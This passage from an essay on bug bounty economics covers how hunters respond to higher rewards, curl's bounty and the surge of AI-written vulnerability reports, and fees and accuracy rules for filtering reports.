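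effort = chance that a severe flaw remains × (value of reputation + bounty) / (number of searchers × cost of effort)

The people searching for bugs include attackers as well as honest experts. A higher bounty for severe flaws makes experts search harder but doesn't affect non-experts, whose effort depends on the bounty for minor flaws.

The basic model keeps the number of hunters fixed, so only effort can change. In an extension, hunters with more expertise have better outside options, and a higher bounty for severe flaws attracts more expert people. Either mechanism could produce Google's results.

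### Better hunters or harder work?

The productive newcomers may have been more skilled than earlier ones, or no more skilled but willing to work harder for the higher rewards. Some may have come from other companies' programmes. Wang and colleagues could not separate these possibilities, because they did not know what the newcomers had done before.

The veterans provide better evidence of a change in effort because they had already joined when Google raised its rewards, much like the proofreaders who learned of a bonus only after accepting the job. But a skilled veteran who had stopped hunting at Google might have come back in July, which would be a composition effect even though it would look like extra work by an existing participant. Records of the same people's activity across several companies would help distinguish the two.

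A company planning another increase would benefit from knowing whether higher rewards get more work from its current hunters or attract new ones. Current hunters have limited time, so higher rewards will eventually stop getting more work from them. Skilled people could keep arriving from elsewhere, at least until rival companies raise their own rewards.

It is also unclear whether the share of reports that were valid rose, because Wang and colleagues counted only valid bugs, not all submitted reports. If hunters sent in more speculative reports in the hope of a $101,010 reward, Google's engineers would have had more triage to do, and these figures would not show it.

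### Other possible causes

In October 2024 Google moved its cloud products into a separate programme with similar rewards, and the publicity may have attracted extra reports. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without cloud bugs, which left 500 bugs from 266 people. The overall rise disappeared, but top-tier and high-merit bugs still increased. A large grant to some of the best hunters in December could have hidden an overall rise by drawing them away from ordinary hunting. Still, the evidence that higher rewards increased the total number of bugs is much weaker than the evidence that they increased the number of valuable ones.

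Google also changed the categories in its reward table. The top column, which had covered applications that could let an attacker take over a Google account, now covered a set of top-tier sites and flaws with global impact. If reviewers assigned tiers according to the table in force at the time, relabelling could explain some of the rise in top-tier flaws. It would not explain the rise in high-merit reports.

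The average reward in the comparison programmes rose by 76%, although their reward tables did not change. People may have found more valuable bugs by chance, or reviewers may have become more generous. If reviewers became more generous throughout Google, the comparison programmes do not show what would have happened without a pay increase.

Six months is also too short to show whether the effect lasts. Wang and colleagues looked at the counts up to September 2025, a period when several other causes also affected them. The total number of bugs kept growing and more newcomers arrived, but top-tier and high-merit bugs tapered off later in the year. Hunters may have found the easier top-tier flaws in late 2024 and left the harder ones. In that case, part of the increase came from bugs they would have found later anyway, and the elasticity from the first six months overstates the lasting effect.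 Google still benefits from learning about a flaw sooner, since an attacker has less time to find it.

### How a low average can hide a high response

In *Hacking for good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) made the first academic estimate of how bug hunters respond to pay. They used more than 3,800 monthly observations of programmes on HackerOne from August 2014 to January 2020. The programmes had received over 50,000 valid reports.

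In their main analysis, doubling a programme's average bounty is associated with about 0.5 more valid reports a month. The median programme received four a month, so the elasticity at that level is between 0.1 and 0.2, close to Wang and colleagues' figure of 0.21 for all bugs.

Sridhar and Ng concluded that money is not the main motive for most hunters, so companies with small budgets can still benefit from bounties. That may be true for ordinary flaws, but a count of valid reports gives a minor flaw the same weight as one that exposes every customer's data.

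Suppose a programme pays $1,000 for an ordinary flaw and $10,000 for a top one, and receives 30 ordinary flaws and one top flaw a month. It then triples the top reward to $30,000. Hunters respond by finding three top flaws a month, and still find 30 ordinary ones.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top flaws | 1 | 3 | 200% |
| Reward for a top flaw | $10,000 | $30,000 | 200% |
| All flaws | 31 | 33 | 6% |
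| Average reward | $1,290 | $3,636 | 182% |

The elasticity is 1 for top flaws but only 0.04 for all flaws, so a manager who saw only the overall figure would conclude that the higher reward had achieved almost nothing. One reason the overall figure is so low is that top flaws are rare, so even a large increase in their number hardly changes the total. Another is that the average reward rises partly because expensive flaws now make up more of the total, which makes the reward increase look larger than it was for most hunters.

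Google's figures show the same effect. Top-tier flaws were about 1% of bugs before Google raised its bounties, so a tenfold rise in those flaws added only three bugs to a monthly total of 35.

Sridhar and Ng think their estimate is probably too low, because they could not measure how severe the flaws were. Severe flaws pay more but are harder to find, so a month with a high average bounty may have few reports even if high bounties attract hunters. They also had no sudden change in rewards like Google's to study, so their estimate comes from differences that may have had causes other than pay.

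HackerOne's managers said that new hunters care little about how much a bounty pays because they want exposure, while the best hunters have more opportunities and respond more strongly to pay. This is only the managers' impression, but it agrees with Google's results.

The overall elasticity limits how much the most productive hunters' report counts could be responding to higher pay. Sridhar and Ng cite a figure that the top 7% of hunters submit nearly 40% of valid reports. If the overall elasticity is 0.2 and nobody else responds, the elasticity of this group's reports would be about 0.5. A stronger response could go unnoticed only if these hunters reported more valuable flaws instead of minor ones, so that their number of reports changed little. Google's veterans seem to have done something like this.

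### What hunters want besides money

Hunters rank money as the main benefit of their work, but only by a small margin, which seems compatible with such a low elasticity. Akgul and colleagues turned hunters' survey answers into scores that predict how often a hunter would rate one benefit above another. Money scored 0.191 and learning 0.170, so hunters would rate money above learning only 53% of the time (0.191 divided by the sum of the two scores). They would rate money above enjoyment 58% of the time.

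Eight of the 24 hunters interviewed said other motives mattered more to them than money. One looked for programmes that paid nothing because flaws were easier to find there. Another preferred a programme without very large payouts because they had learned it well enough to find more bugs in it. Hunters who think this way have little reason to switch programmes when a company raises its top reward.

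The interviews also give direct evidence of the split that Wang and colleagues inferred. Three hunters who specialised in severe flaws wanted large rewards for them and cared less about the other rewards. Three others looked mainly at the rewards for low- and medium-severity flaws because they did not expect to find a critical one. Six people are too few to show how common each attitude is, but their reasoning matches the difference between the beginner and the expert at the start of this section.

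Other motives also reduce the response to money in the model from *Merchants of Vulnerabilities*, because effort depends on the sum of reputation and bounty. If a report brings $1,000 in cash and recognition worth another $1,000, doubling the bounty raises both the total and effort by half, so the elasticity is 0.5. If the recognition is worth $9,000, the elasticity is 0.1.

To explain the HackerOne estimate, an elasticity between 0.1 and 0.2, on their own, learning, enjoyment and recognition would have to be worth four to nine times the bounty. The median bounty in Sridhar and Ng's data was $367, so they would have to be worth about $1,500 to $3,300 per report. Some hunters may value them that highly, but it seems a lot for a typical report. Limited time and the lack of a severity measure probably explain part of the low figure.

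In the model, a company can offer recognition in place of some of the bounty, and each extra dollar's worth lowers its best bounty for a severe flaw by 50 cents. But hunters rated reputation near the bottom of their list. Sridhar and Ng likewise found that fame hardly helps a programme. A programme in the top quarter by Twitter followers received only about 0.09 more valid reports a month than one in the bottom quarter. Since hunters want to learn, a company may do better by letting them read past reports. Of the 24 hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed, 18 said they learned from published reports of other people's bugs.

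### Competition for hunters

Hunters tend to move to newly launched programmes, and *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* finds that the incentive to stay in an old one fades quickly. Within one programme, the number of hunters who reach their k-th bug falls roughly as 1/k^1.85, while the total reward they have earned by then grows as k^1.40. The product of the two measures the incentive to continue, and by the tenth bug it has fallen to about a third of its starting value. Across all programmes combined, the product rises slowly, so hunters benefit from continuing to hunt but switching programmes.

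In the same data, each programme that opened on HackerOne was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme that month. A later undergraduate thesis, Sridhar's *Hacking for Good* (2019), also found that new programmes take reports from existing ones, but Sridhar and Ng (2021) found no significant effect. Their estimates were still negative, and the main ones were too imprecise to rule out a loss.

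If hunters do move, some of Google's gain came from other companies' programmes. As far as Wang and colleagues could tell, no other major programme raised its rewards significantly during the study period. Their elasticities therefore describe the effect of one company raising its rewards while its rivals do not. If every company tripled its top reward, each would probably gain fewer skilled hunters, although some people might take up hunting or spend more time on it.

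A hunter who finds a serious flaw may be able to sell it instead of reporting it for a bounty. Exploit brokers, who buy and resell flaws, often pay far more than bug bounties, but only for a small range of flaws. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* models people who can either report a flaw or exploit it themselves. A bounty leads some of them to report, which gives the company extra searchers and fewer attackers. The remaining attackers may search harder, but in the model the company is still more secure overall.

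More people hunted for bugs when the pandemic worsened their other options. *The Simple Economics of an External Shock* (Zrahia, Gandal and colleagues, 2022) compared activity on Bugcrowd, one of HackerOne's main rivals, between March and May of each year from 2017 to 2021. The number of active hunters rose sharply in spring 2020, when many people lost their jobs or went on leave. Google's pay increase, by contrast, had left the number of newcomers almost unchanged.

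The number of programmes had grown only slightly, and most of the extra valid reports were duplicates, which usually earn nothing. The share of valid reports that earned money fell from about 36% in 2019 to 16% in 2020.

Zrahia and colleagues could not observe who had lost a job, and some of the new hunters may have had more free time during lockdown. Either way, the larger pool mostly found the same flaws several times. In spring 2021, total reports fell sharply and the paid share returned to roughly its 2019 level.

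## What happens when writing a report costs almost nothing

The people who took up bug hunting in spring 2020 still had to write their own reports. To convince an engineer that they had found a flaw, they had to read the code, work out how an attack might succeed and explain it. That effort screened participants, although no programme had intended it to.

Suppose a valid report earns $500, and a plausible one takes three hours to write for someone whose time is worth $20 an hour. Writing it costs $60, so there is no financial reason to write a report with less than a 12% chance of being valid. If an AI tool produces the same text for $1, that threshold falls to 0.2%.

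Reports have become easier to write but not to check. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and is still one of its lead developers, gives an example from December 2023. Someone claimed in a report that part of curl could write more data into a block of memory than the block could hold, a common type of security flaw. The report was neat and detailed and proposed a fix, and its sender had a decent reputation on HackerOne. After 19 minutes, Stenberg had read the code three times without finding the flaw. He asked the sender to explain, got invented details in reply, and closed the report that afternoon.

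Some people had always run a scanner over the code and sent in the results unchecked, hoping for a few dollars. The curl team could usually reject those reports within minutes because they looked bad, but a bad report that seems credible takes much longer to disprove.

### The curl bounty from 2019 to January 2026

curl began paying for reports in April 2019. Over the next five and a half years it received 477 of them, according to Stenberg, in *curl bug-bounty stats*. The team confirmed 73 as security vulnerabilities, or 15%. Another 92 described ordinary bugs, and 311 described nothing wrong at all. Rewards ran from about $500 for a minor flaw to almost $5,000 for a serious one. Only 27 people ever earned one, and a single hunter, Harry Sintonen, accounted for 25 of the 69 rewarded flaws.

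At that point Stenberg called the bounty an undisputed success, but by July 2025 he was considering ending it. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimated that about 5% of that year's reports were genuine and about 20% were AI *slop*, his word for machine-written reports of flaws that do not exist. He suspected that AI had also helped write some of the other bad reports.

Each report to curl occupied three or four of the seven people on its security team for half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. If 15% of reports are genuine, the team spends 10 to 80 hours per real vulnerability, and if 5% are, it spends 30 to 240. Some members had only about three hours a week for the project, so one convincing false report could take up all of a volunteer's time for that week.

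In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) announced on 26 January that curl would stop paying rewards at the end of the month. The programme had by then paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. The team had confirmed more than 15% of reports in earlier years, but less than 5% in 2025.

Besides AI, Stenberg considered another possible cause, that hunters had already found the easy flaws in the first five years, which would lower the hit rate of everyone still looking. This now seems less likely to be a main cause, because people with better tools found dozens more flaws in the following months. He also complained about reporters who argued at length that a trivial bug was a disaster and never helped to fix it.

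HackerOne gave the curl team figures for other open-source programmes over the same four quarters. Reports to curl had risen sharply, while reports to comparable programmes, such as those of the programming tools Ruby, Node and Rails, had stayed flat or fallen slightly. Stenberg suspected that money was a large part of curl's problem, but these other programmes paid for reports too, and anyone could have used the same AI tools on their code. A reward and an easy way to write reports were evidently not enough to cause a sharp rise in reports in 2025. curl may have attracted more speculative reports because it is well known and finding a flaw in it looks good on a CV, but Stenberg left the question open.

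### After the rewards stopped

When curl ended the rewards, it also stopped taking reports through HackerOne and asked people to use GitHub, the site that hosts its code. Stenberg said the flow of reports then "dried out substantially". He thought the lack of money might explain the drop, but so might the move, if people had not yet worked out where to send their reports.

GitHub's reporting system lacked features the team needed, such as private notes and a way to publish rejected reports. On 1 March curl went back to HackerOne, still without rewards. Seven weeks later, *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reported that the slop had gone and that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate.

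| Period | Rewards | Where people sent reports | Number of reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | About $500 to $5,000 | HackerOne | About 7 a month | 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | More than double earlier years | Below 5% |
| February 2026 | None | GitHub | Far fewer | No figure |
| March and April 2026 | None | HackerOne | About double 2025 | 15–16% |

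Curl had not returned to normal by spring 2026, although the last column makes it look that way. For every 100 reports curl received in 2025, it received about 200 in the same length of time in spring 2026. Of the 100, fewer than 5 were vulnerabilities and more than 95 were not. Of the 200, about 31 were vulnerabilities and 169 were not. The team was therefore getting at least six times as many real vulnerabilities, but also many more reports that were not vulnerabilities.

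Those other reports had improved, however. In 2026, about 43% of reports to curl described what Stenberg calls "just a bug", up from 19% in the first five and a half years. Including vulnerabilities, nearly 60% of reports identified something worth fixing, up from 35%.

The pace did not let up, and by May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. It had already confirmed 12 vulnerabilities for its next release, a record. The release of 14 October fixed 22 vulnerabilities, including the first the team had rated high severity since 2023. Luna Tong of Anthropic found that one with OSS Scanner, a service that scans important open-source software for security flaws.

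### Rewards, platforms and better models

The theory partly supports the idea that curl removed the noise by removing the money, though this history doesn't prove it. In the earlier example, a cut from $1,000 to $250 drove out the expert but not the mass submitter. A cut to zero would drive out both, but it would keep anyone who hunts bugs for learning, enjoyment or recognition.

Stenberg had expected curl's most valued reporters to keep coming forward without rewards. He had also warned in 2025 that ending rewards might not stop the flood of bad reports, because many of the people sending them sincerely thought they were helping.

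After curl stopped paying rewards, reports slowed for about a month and then reached twice their previous rate. Money alone doesn't easily explain this volume, because curl should have received fewer reports without rewards if rewards had drawn most of them.

Better AI models explain that rise more easily. HackerOne dates the surge across its whole platform to February 2026, when more advanced models and tools came out, according to *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026). Curl's rewards ended that same month. When someone on Mastodon asked what curl had done to improve the quality of its reports, Stenberg replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed" (bagder, 2026). His answer leaves out that curl had ended its rewards and changed platform twice within five weeks, but he was in a good position to see how the reports had changed. Almost all of them now showed signs of AI, and most were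 very good.

Other projects reported the same improvement. When Stenberg asked on Mastodon whether their reports had changed too, people from more than twenty projects said yes, including the Linux kernel, Python, Wireshark and Firefox. He calls the poll unscientific, and people who had noticed a change were more likely to answer. Firefox is still informative because it pays bounties. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) changed the rules in March to favour original research over results that existing tools or Mozilla's own checks would produce. If a paying programme got better reports in the same spring, ending rewards was not necessary for the improvement.

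Nextcloud, which makes software for storing and sharing files, had the opposite experience. In mid-April 2026 it was still paying up to $10,000 for a critical flaw, and it already required people to reproduce a flaw themselves and prove it with screenshots. On 21 April it changed its policy to end the payments. A day later it changed "discontinued" to "temporarily suspended" and blamed a large number of illegitimate AI-generated reports. Stenberg announced the end of slop at curl that same day. As the money explanation would predict, the programme that paid was overwhelmed by bad reports and the unpaid one was not.

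The evidence from Nextcloud and Firefox conflicts, and neither published enough to resolve it. In curl's case, I think better models probably account for the extra vulnerabilities and most of the extra reports, while ending rewards may have helped keep the worst reports away. We can't tell from curl's own figures how much ending rewards helped, because everything changed within a few weeks.

### The Internet Bug Bounty and the projects it paid for

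The Internet Bug Bounty may offer a cleaner test. This fund, which software companies support and HackerOne runs, had provided much of curl's reward money. It had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012, four-fifths for finding flaws and one-fifth to support fixing them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. By early April 2026 the fund had stopped accepting new submissions.

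HackerOne gave a different reason from Nextcloud. It said AI was helping people find flaws faster than open-source projects could fix them, and did not complain of false reports. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, saw the same trend behind the decision and thought curl had been slightly ahead of it. In the week he described, curl received seven reports and confirmed one.

The pause ended rewards at projects that had not chosen to end them. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs, had paid hunters through the fund since 2016 and has no bounty budget of its own. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* announced that rewards would stop but that people should keep reporting flaws through HackerOne. Node.js lost its rewards without changing platform, and it had not had the flood of reports that curl had in 2025. Comparing its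 reports before and after the pause with those of a project that kept paying would show the effect of money much better than curl's reports can. The comparison would still need care because the models kept improving throughout.

The pause also raises the question of what a bounty is for. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, slides for an October talk, Stenberg (2026) describes the old purpose as paying people to spend time and energy looking for flaws. If an ordinary flaw now takes a few prompts to find, a project can get reports of it without paying, and the money may do more good if spent on repairs. curl still offers no rewards. The argument is weaker for flaws that the tools miss, since skilled people still need a long time to find those. Mozilla's new rules fit this distinction, as does GitHub's decision to pay less in its public programme and more to researchers it invites.

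### What the platforms recorded

curl is one project, and an unusual one. HackerOne's records cover many companies, most of which have far more money for triage. In March 2026 the platform received 46,947 reports, 76% more than a year earlier, according to Rice (2026), in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis*. About 25% were valid, the same share as before.

The share of reports that were valid stayed constant as the total grew, which meant more work. The figures imply about 11,700 valid reports in the month, up from 6,700, and about 35,200 invalid ones, up from 20,000. The share of valid reports that described high or critical flaws rose to 32%, from between 26% and 28%, so the number of serious flaws reported roughly doubled. Companies fixed only 19% more flaws than a year earlier, and the backlog reached a record.

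Bugcrowd gave a bleaker account of the same month. Its submissions more than quadrupled in three weeks, and most were false alarms or poor AI-written reports, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Most reports to HackerOne were also invalid, since only 25% were valid, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Each company also has an interest in how the story is told. Rice, a co-founder of HackerOne, uses the figures to argue that companies need better validation, which HackerOne sells.

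The valid share could also stay at 25% if skilled hunters sent more good reports while newcomers sent more bad ones. Rice credits skilled researchers who use AI to do more of what they already did well. But Ross McKerchar, the security chief at Sophos, told the Financial Times that the senders were a mix of amateurs trying AI for the first time, AI developers with fully automated systems for scanning and submitting, and experienced researchers whom the tools had misled.

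By the third quarter of 2026, HackerOne's volume was 130% above the previous year's. Lee says the ratio of good reports to bad was improving, but gives no figure. He also calls January 2026 the last month of a "human-only submission era", which cannot be literally true, because curl had been receiving AI-written reports for two years by then. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) found that hunters said they had used AI in 16% of the reports Wordfence received in late November 2025.

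Wordfence pays hunters to find flaws in software for WordPress, a system for building websites. By spring 2026, about 66% of reports were written with some help from AI, and the total number of reports had grown by 453% since October. Hunters had little reason to lie about using AI, because Wordfence paid the same either way. The company kept its bounty and used AI to speed up triage, but it did not publish the share of reports that were valid, so its figures don't show whether AI made hunters more accurate.

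Open-source projects struggled more than most. Anyone can download and scan their code, and Lee says researchers running similar tools on it often sent duplicates. A company whose programme covers a private system is partly protected because hunters have to probe the system from outside. HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins told The Stack that programmes can control AI-written reports without ending rewards, but that openness and limited resources make this harder for open-source projects.

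### Cheaper reports and more accurate reports

AI tools affect the mix of skill among participants in two ways, which the word "slop" tends to obscure. Some tools write convincing text, which makes a report easier to produce but no more likely to be right. Others find real flaws, so a larger share of their users' reports are right.

Suppose a programme receives 10 reports a month from experts, 60% of which are valid, and 20 from beginners, 10% of which are valid. A writing tool then brings in 100 reports from mass submitters, 1% of which are valid. Later, a better tool raises the valid share to 15% for mass submitters and 30% for beginners, while the experts' share stays at 60%. As before, each report costs $50 to check.

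| | No AI | AI that writes reports | AI that finds flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a month | 30 | 130 | 130 |
| Valid reports | 8 | 9 | 27 |
| Share valid | 27% | 7% | 21% |
| Experts' share of valid reports | 75% | 67% | 22% |
| Checking cost per valid report | $188 | $722 | $241 |

The writing tool adds 100 reports, only one of them valid. The experts remain and are as good as before, but an engineer now has to read 13 reports to find each one of theirs. This resembles curl's situation in 2025. The better tool triples the number of valid reports, but the share of reports that are valid stays below its original level, and most of the valid ones now come from people with little skill of their own.

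That last change makes it harder to judge people by their record. A high hit rate used to be decent evidence that someone understood the software. Once a good tool can supply most of the accuracy, a high hit rate may only reflect which tool someone subscribes to, and a beginner's record can improve overnight when a new model comes out. Stenberg writes that most reports to curl now come from people who have never reported anything to it. In the bounty's first years, one man found more than a third of the flaws that earned rewards.

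AI can also lower the hit rate of people who used to be careful, as McKerchar observed. In 2025 Stenberg noticed that reports with no obvious sign of AI had become worse too. He presumed that AI had misled the people who wrote them, and that these people had hidden their use of it better. If a chatbot's confident explanation convinces a hunter that a finding with a 5% chance of being valid has a 50% chance, they will send it in good faith, and a lower reward will do little to stop them.

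In early November 2026, Anthropic's scanner, a current tool that runs with little human involvement, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once, at the project's request. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the team confirmed five of them, or 11%. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, so its suggested fix would have created the flaw it warned about.

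Five of the 45 findings, or 11%, were vulnerabilities, which by the bounty's old standard is a lower hit rate than curl's average in 2026. But 41 of them, or 91%, identified something that needed fixing, compared with nearly 60% of ordinary reports. The scanner was very good at finding mistakes in the code but poor at determining whether an attacker could use them. By then, curl had also adopted a stricter definition of a vulnerability, which would have lowered the 11% somewhat. A programme that rewards only vulnerabilities would have paid for five of these findings and rejected the other 40, most of which were correct.

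### The work of checking good reports

A higher share of valid reports does not necessarily reduce triage work. Good reports take longer to process than bad ones, because somebody has to establish what the flaw does, how serious it is and when it entered the code, and then write a fix and a public warning. In his October slides, Stenberg says this takes hours to days per report. He describes the reports as easy to generate, hard to process and rarely accompanied by a fix. They are also hundreds of lines long. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) says that they are typically accurate but "much too wordy", and that a project cannot ignore real vulnerabilities just because it dislikes how people found them.

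AI has begun to reduce the work of checking reports as well. HackerOne's software agents now close clear-cut duplicates, spam and out-of-scope reports, which make up close to half of the reports the platform receives. Lee says the agents are at least as accurate on these as human analysts. This probably saves much less than half of the time spent checking. If an easy report takes a person five minutes and a difficult one takes three hours, handing over the easy half saves less than 3% of the time.

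The people who review the reports can leave too. Most of curl's security team have other jobs. Stenberg already worked 50 hours a week, and by May he was spending nearly all his days on reports and his wife had become worried about his hours. The team took all of July off from vulnerability reports, and only one reached him by private email. He called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long time, and several other open-source projects followed curl's example.

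Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, which spreads the work of assessing and fixing them among more people. Over 90% of past submissions fell below high severity. Stenberg accepts that the change also gives attackers slightly longer to exploit each flaw before users receive the fix.

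## Entry fees, deposits and accuracy rules

A programme that gets too many bad reports can still pay for good ones while charging an entry fee, making people pay for invalid reports, or turning away people with poor records. Economists have studied entry fees mostly in contests, where an organiser offers a prize for the best piece of work.

### How a fee can improve the best entry

*Crowdsourcing with Endogenous Entry* (Ghosh and McAfee, 2018) models a contest in which each person decides whether to enter and how good an entry to produce. Even the worst entry takes some effort, because the entrant has to read and understand the task. The organiser ranks the entries and pays prizes by rank.

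Suppose two people might enter a contest with a $1,000 prize. Understanding the task takes $100 worth of an entrant's time, and the quality of the entry depends only on how much further effort they make. An entrant who makes no further effort wins only if the other person stays away. In equilibrium, each person stays away 10% of the time, because a 10% chance of winning $1,000 just covers the $100. The better entry takes $567 worth of further effort on average, counting a contest with no entries as zero.

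The organiser could pay each entrant $50 out of the prize, or charge each entrant a fee and give the fees to the winner.

| | Chance that each person enters | Average effort in the best entry | Chance of no entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 subsidy for each entrant | 95% | $553 | 0.3% |
| No subsidy or fee | 90% | $567 | 1% |
| $50 fee, passed to the winner | 86% | $577 | 2% |
| $250 fee, passed to the winner | 72% | $591 | 8% |
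| $1,000 fee, passed to the winner | 45% | $516 | 30% |

The subsidy narrows the gap between winning and losing, so each entrant tries less hard. This outweighs the benefit of attracting more entrants, even though the best of many entries tends to beat the best of a few. Ghosh and McAfee prove that if the organiser cannot charge anyone and pays out the same amount on average, giving the whole prize to the winner produces the best top entry. Charging an entry fee and passing it on to the winner widens the gap further, so entrants work harder, though fewer people enter.

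The theorem covers only small fees. In this example the best fee is about $250, and a much larger one leaves too many contests with no entrants. The proof also assumes that the cost of an entry does not rise too steeply with its quality. A fee that improves the best entry may not improve the average. Ghosh and McAfee find that a subsidy is better for average quality if costs rise exponentially with quality and the prize is large. An organiser who needs many decent entries may therefore want a subsidy, while one who needs a single excellent entry may want a fee.

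Ghosh and McAfee's model assumes that everyone is equally able, so a fee can change how many people enter and how hard they try, but not how skilled they are. They defend the assumption with tasks such as writing product reviews, where effort matters more than talent. The assumption fits bug hunting badly, so their theorem does not show that a fee would raise the average skill of a programme's hunters.

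### Contests between unequal researchers

Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, had already argued against free entry to research tournaments, in which a sponsor pays a fixed prize for the most valuable innovation. Each researcher puts in less effort as the number of contestants grows. Luck matters more in Taylor's model than in Ghosh and McAfee's, because researchers pay for a random draw of quality and choose only whether to take part in each period.

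Fullerton and McAfee (1999), in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, let researchers differ in how cheaply they can do the work. They find that the best number of contestants is often just two. The reason is easiest to see when the contestants are equally efficient. The sponsor can recover their profits through an entry fee, and so ends up paying

total cost = cost of the research + number of contestants × fixed cost of each

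If a sponsor wants $1,000 of research and each contestant has a fixed cost of $100, the total cost is $1,200 with two contestants and $2,000 with ten. With two, the sponsor would offer a $2,000 prize and charge each a $400 entry fee, for a net cost of $1,200. A single contestant would cost less but would have no rival to beat. When researchers' costs differ, the third-best researcher also has higher costs than either of the top two.

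The sponsor still has to find the best two. Fullerton and McAfee show that the usual auctions for places generally fail to select them, even though better researchers should be willing to pay more, because the value of a place depends on who else gets one. A strong researcher who only just wins a place will probably face even stronger rivals, so the place may be worth no more to them than it would be to a weaker researcher with weaker rivals. Willingness to pay an entry fee therefore shouldn't be taken as proof of skill. Fullerton and McAfee propose another auction format that does select the best.

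*Performance Responses to Competition across Skill-Levels in Rank Order Tournaments* covers 2,775 contestants whom the organisers randomly assigned to 755 software contests. It reports that most contestants did worse when they had more rivals, while the most skilled did better. A fee that reduced the number of entrants could therefore improve most contestants' performance but worsen that of the most skilled, which would do more harm than good if only the best entry counts.

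An ordinary bug bounty pays for every new flaw, so two hunters would rarely be enough. Someone also has to read the bad entries, and these contest models leave out that work.

### How much checking an accuracy threshold requires

Hunters have no reason to check their findings if they lose nothing by submitting invalid reports. Laszka and colleagues studied three rules that might change this, including an *accuracy threshold*, which admits only hunters whose past reports were valid often enough.

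Suppose a share Φ of a hunter's findings are real. The hunter checks some findings, discards those that turn out to be false, and reports the rest, including the unchecked ones. To make a share α of those reports valid, the hunter must check

share of findings to check = (α − Φ) / (α × (1 − Φ))

Suppose a hunter has 100 findings, of which 20 are real, and half of their reports must be valid. The formula gives 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.8), so they must check 75% of the findings. Of those 75, 15 are real and 60 are false. They report the 15 along with the 25 they did not check, of which five are real. That makes 40 reports, 20 of them valid. If 40 of the 100 findings were real, checking a third of the findings would be enough.

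| Share of findings that are real | Must check, if 15% of reports must be valid | If 20% must be valid | If 50% must be valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | 96% | 99% |
| 10% | 37% | 56% | 89% |
| 20% | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% | 33% |

Even a lenient accuracy threshold forces someone whose findings are rarely real to check almost all of them. Raising the threshold from 15% to 50% adds little to that person's work, but greatly increases the work of people whose findings are real 10% or 20% of the time. A programme that mainly aims to stop mass submitters therefore has little reason to set a high threshold.

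### Rate limits and deductions

Laszka and colleagues compared the threshold with a *rate limit*, which caps the number of reports a hunter can send in a given period, and with what they call a *validation reward*. In the version they analyse, the validation reward is really a penalty: the organisation pays a bounty for each valid report and deducts a fixed sum for each invalid one. A deposit that hunters lose on every invalid report gives them the same incentive. Under either, it pays to check a finding if

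cost of checking < deduction × chance that the finding is false

In the model's numerical example, 20% of findings are real, and a valid report is worth ten times the cost of processing a report.

| Rise in the organisation's payoff, compared with no rule | All hunters equally good at checking | Some hunters worse at checking |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy threshold | 70% | 31% |
| Rate limit | 55% | 13% |
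| Deduction for invalid reports | 69% | 52% |

The accuracy threshold and the deduction for mistakes work about equally well when hunters are alike. When some hunters are slow at checking, the threshold requires them to be as accurate as everyone else, however long that takes, while the deduction lets them check the easy findings and pay for mistakes on the hard ones.

Rate limits are the riskiest of the three rules because they work only within a narrow range. A cap that is too high changes nothing, while one that is too low makes hunters stop looking for flaws they couldn't report, which can leave the organisation worse off than having no rule. The other two rules are much less sensitive to a poor setting, unless the bounty is so low that hunters give up.

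All these gains come from having fewer bad reports to process. But the equations also imply that if all hunters are equally good at checking and a rule makes them check everything, they report 29% fewer real flaws than with no rule, because each flaw takes more work. The organisation still gains in the example, since four in five of its reports were invalid without the rule. At the same bounty, though, it would lose if a valid report were worth more than about 17 times the cost of processing a report. If processing costs $50, that threshold is about $850, and a serious flaw can be worth far more. The organisation could raise the bounty to restore some of the searching that hunters give up under the rule.

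Laszka and colleagues chose the numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from data. They say other reasonable values gave similar results. The ranking of the rules is more useful than the percentages.

### What happened at HackerOne

HackerOne has used reputation scores, rate limits and an accuracy threshold. Laszka and colleagues report that 54% of submissions were invalid before HackerOne began trying to improve quality, and around 25% afterwards. They attribute the drop to the threshold and the rate limit together, but HackerOne's own posts suggest that the threshold contributed little.

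HackerOne first introduced a public score that rises with valid reports and falls with invalid ones. Three months later, it limited how many reports people with low scores could send. HackerOne's *Improving Signal Over 10,000 Bugs* (2015) gives the figures for each step.

| | Led to a fix | Other accurate reports, including duplicates | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the score | 14% | 33% | 53% |
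| With the score | 20% | 41% | 39% |
| With the score and rate limits | 23% | 41% | 36% |

The share of invalid reports fell by 14 percentage points after the score was introduced, and by three after the rate limits. By March 2016 it was down to 28%, according to HackerOne's *Improving Public Bug Bounty Programs with Signal Requirements*. The same post announced the accuracy threshold as a way to reduce the remaining noise, so the threshold cannot have caused the earlier fall.

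Nor can we tell how many good reports the rules cost. HackerOne published percentages, and the invalid share would fall even if valid reports fell too, as long as invalid ones fell faster. The platform was also growing quickly, so the mix of hunters and programmes may have changed for other reasons. (The 25% of reports that HackerOne counted as valid in March 2026 is probably closest to the first column here, which leaves out duplicates.)

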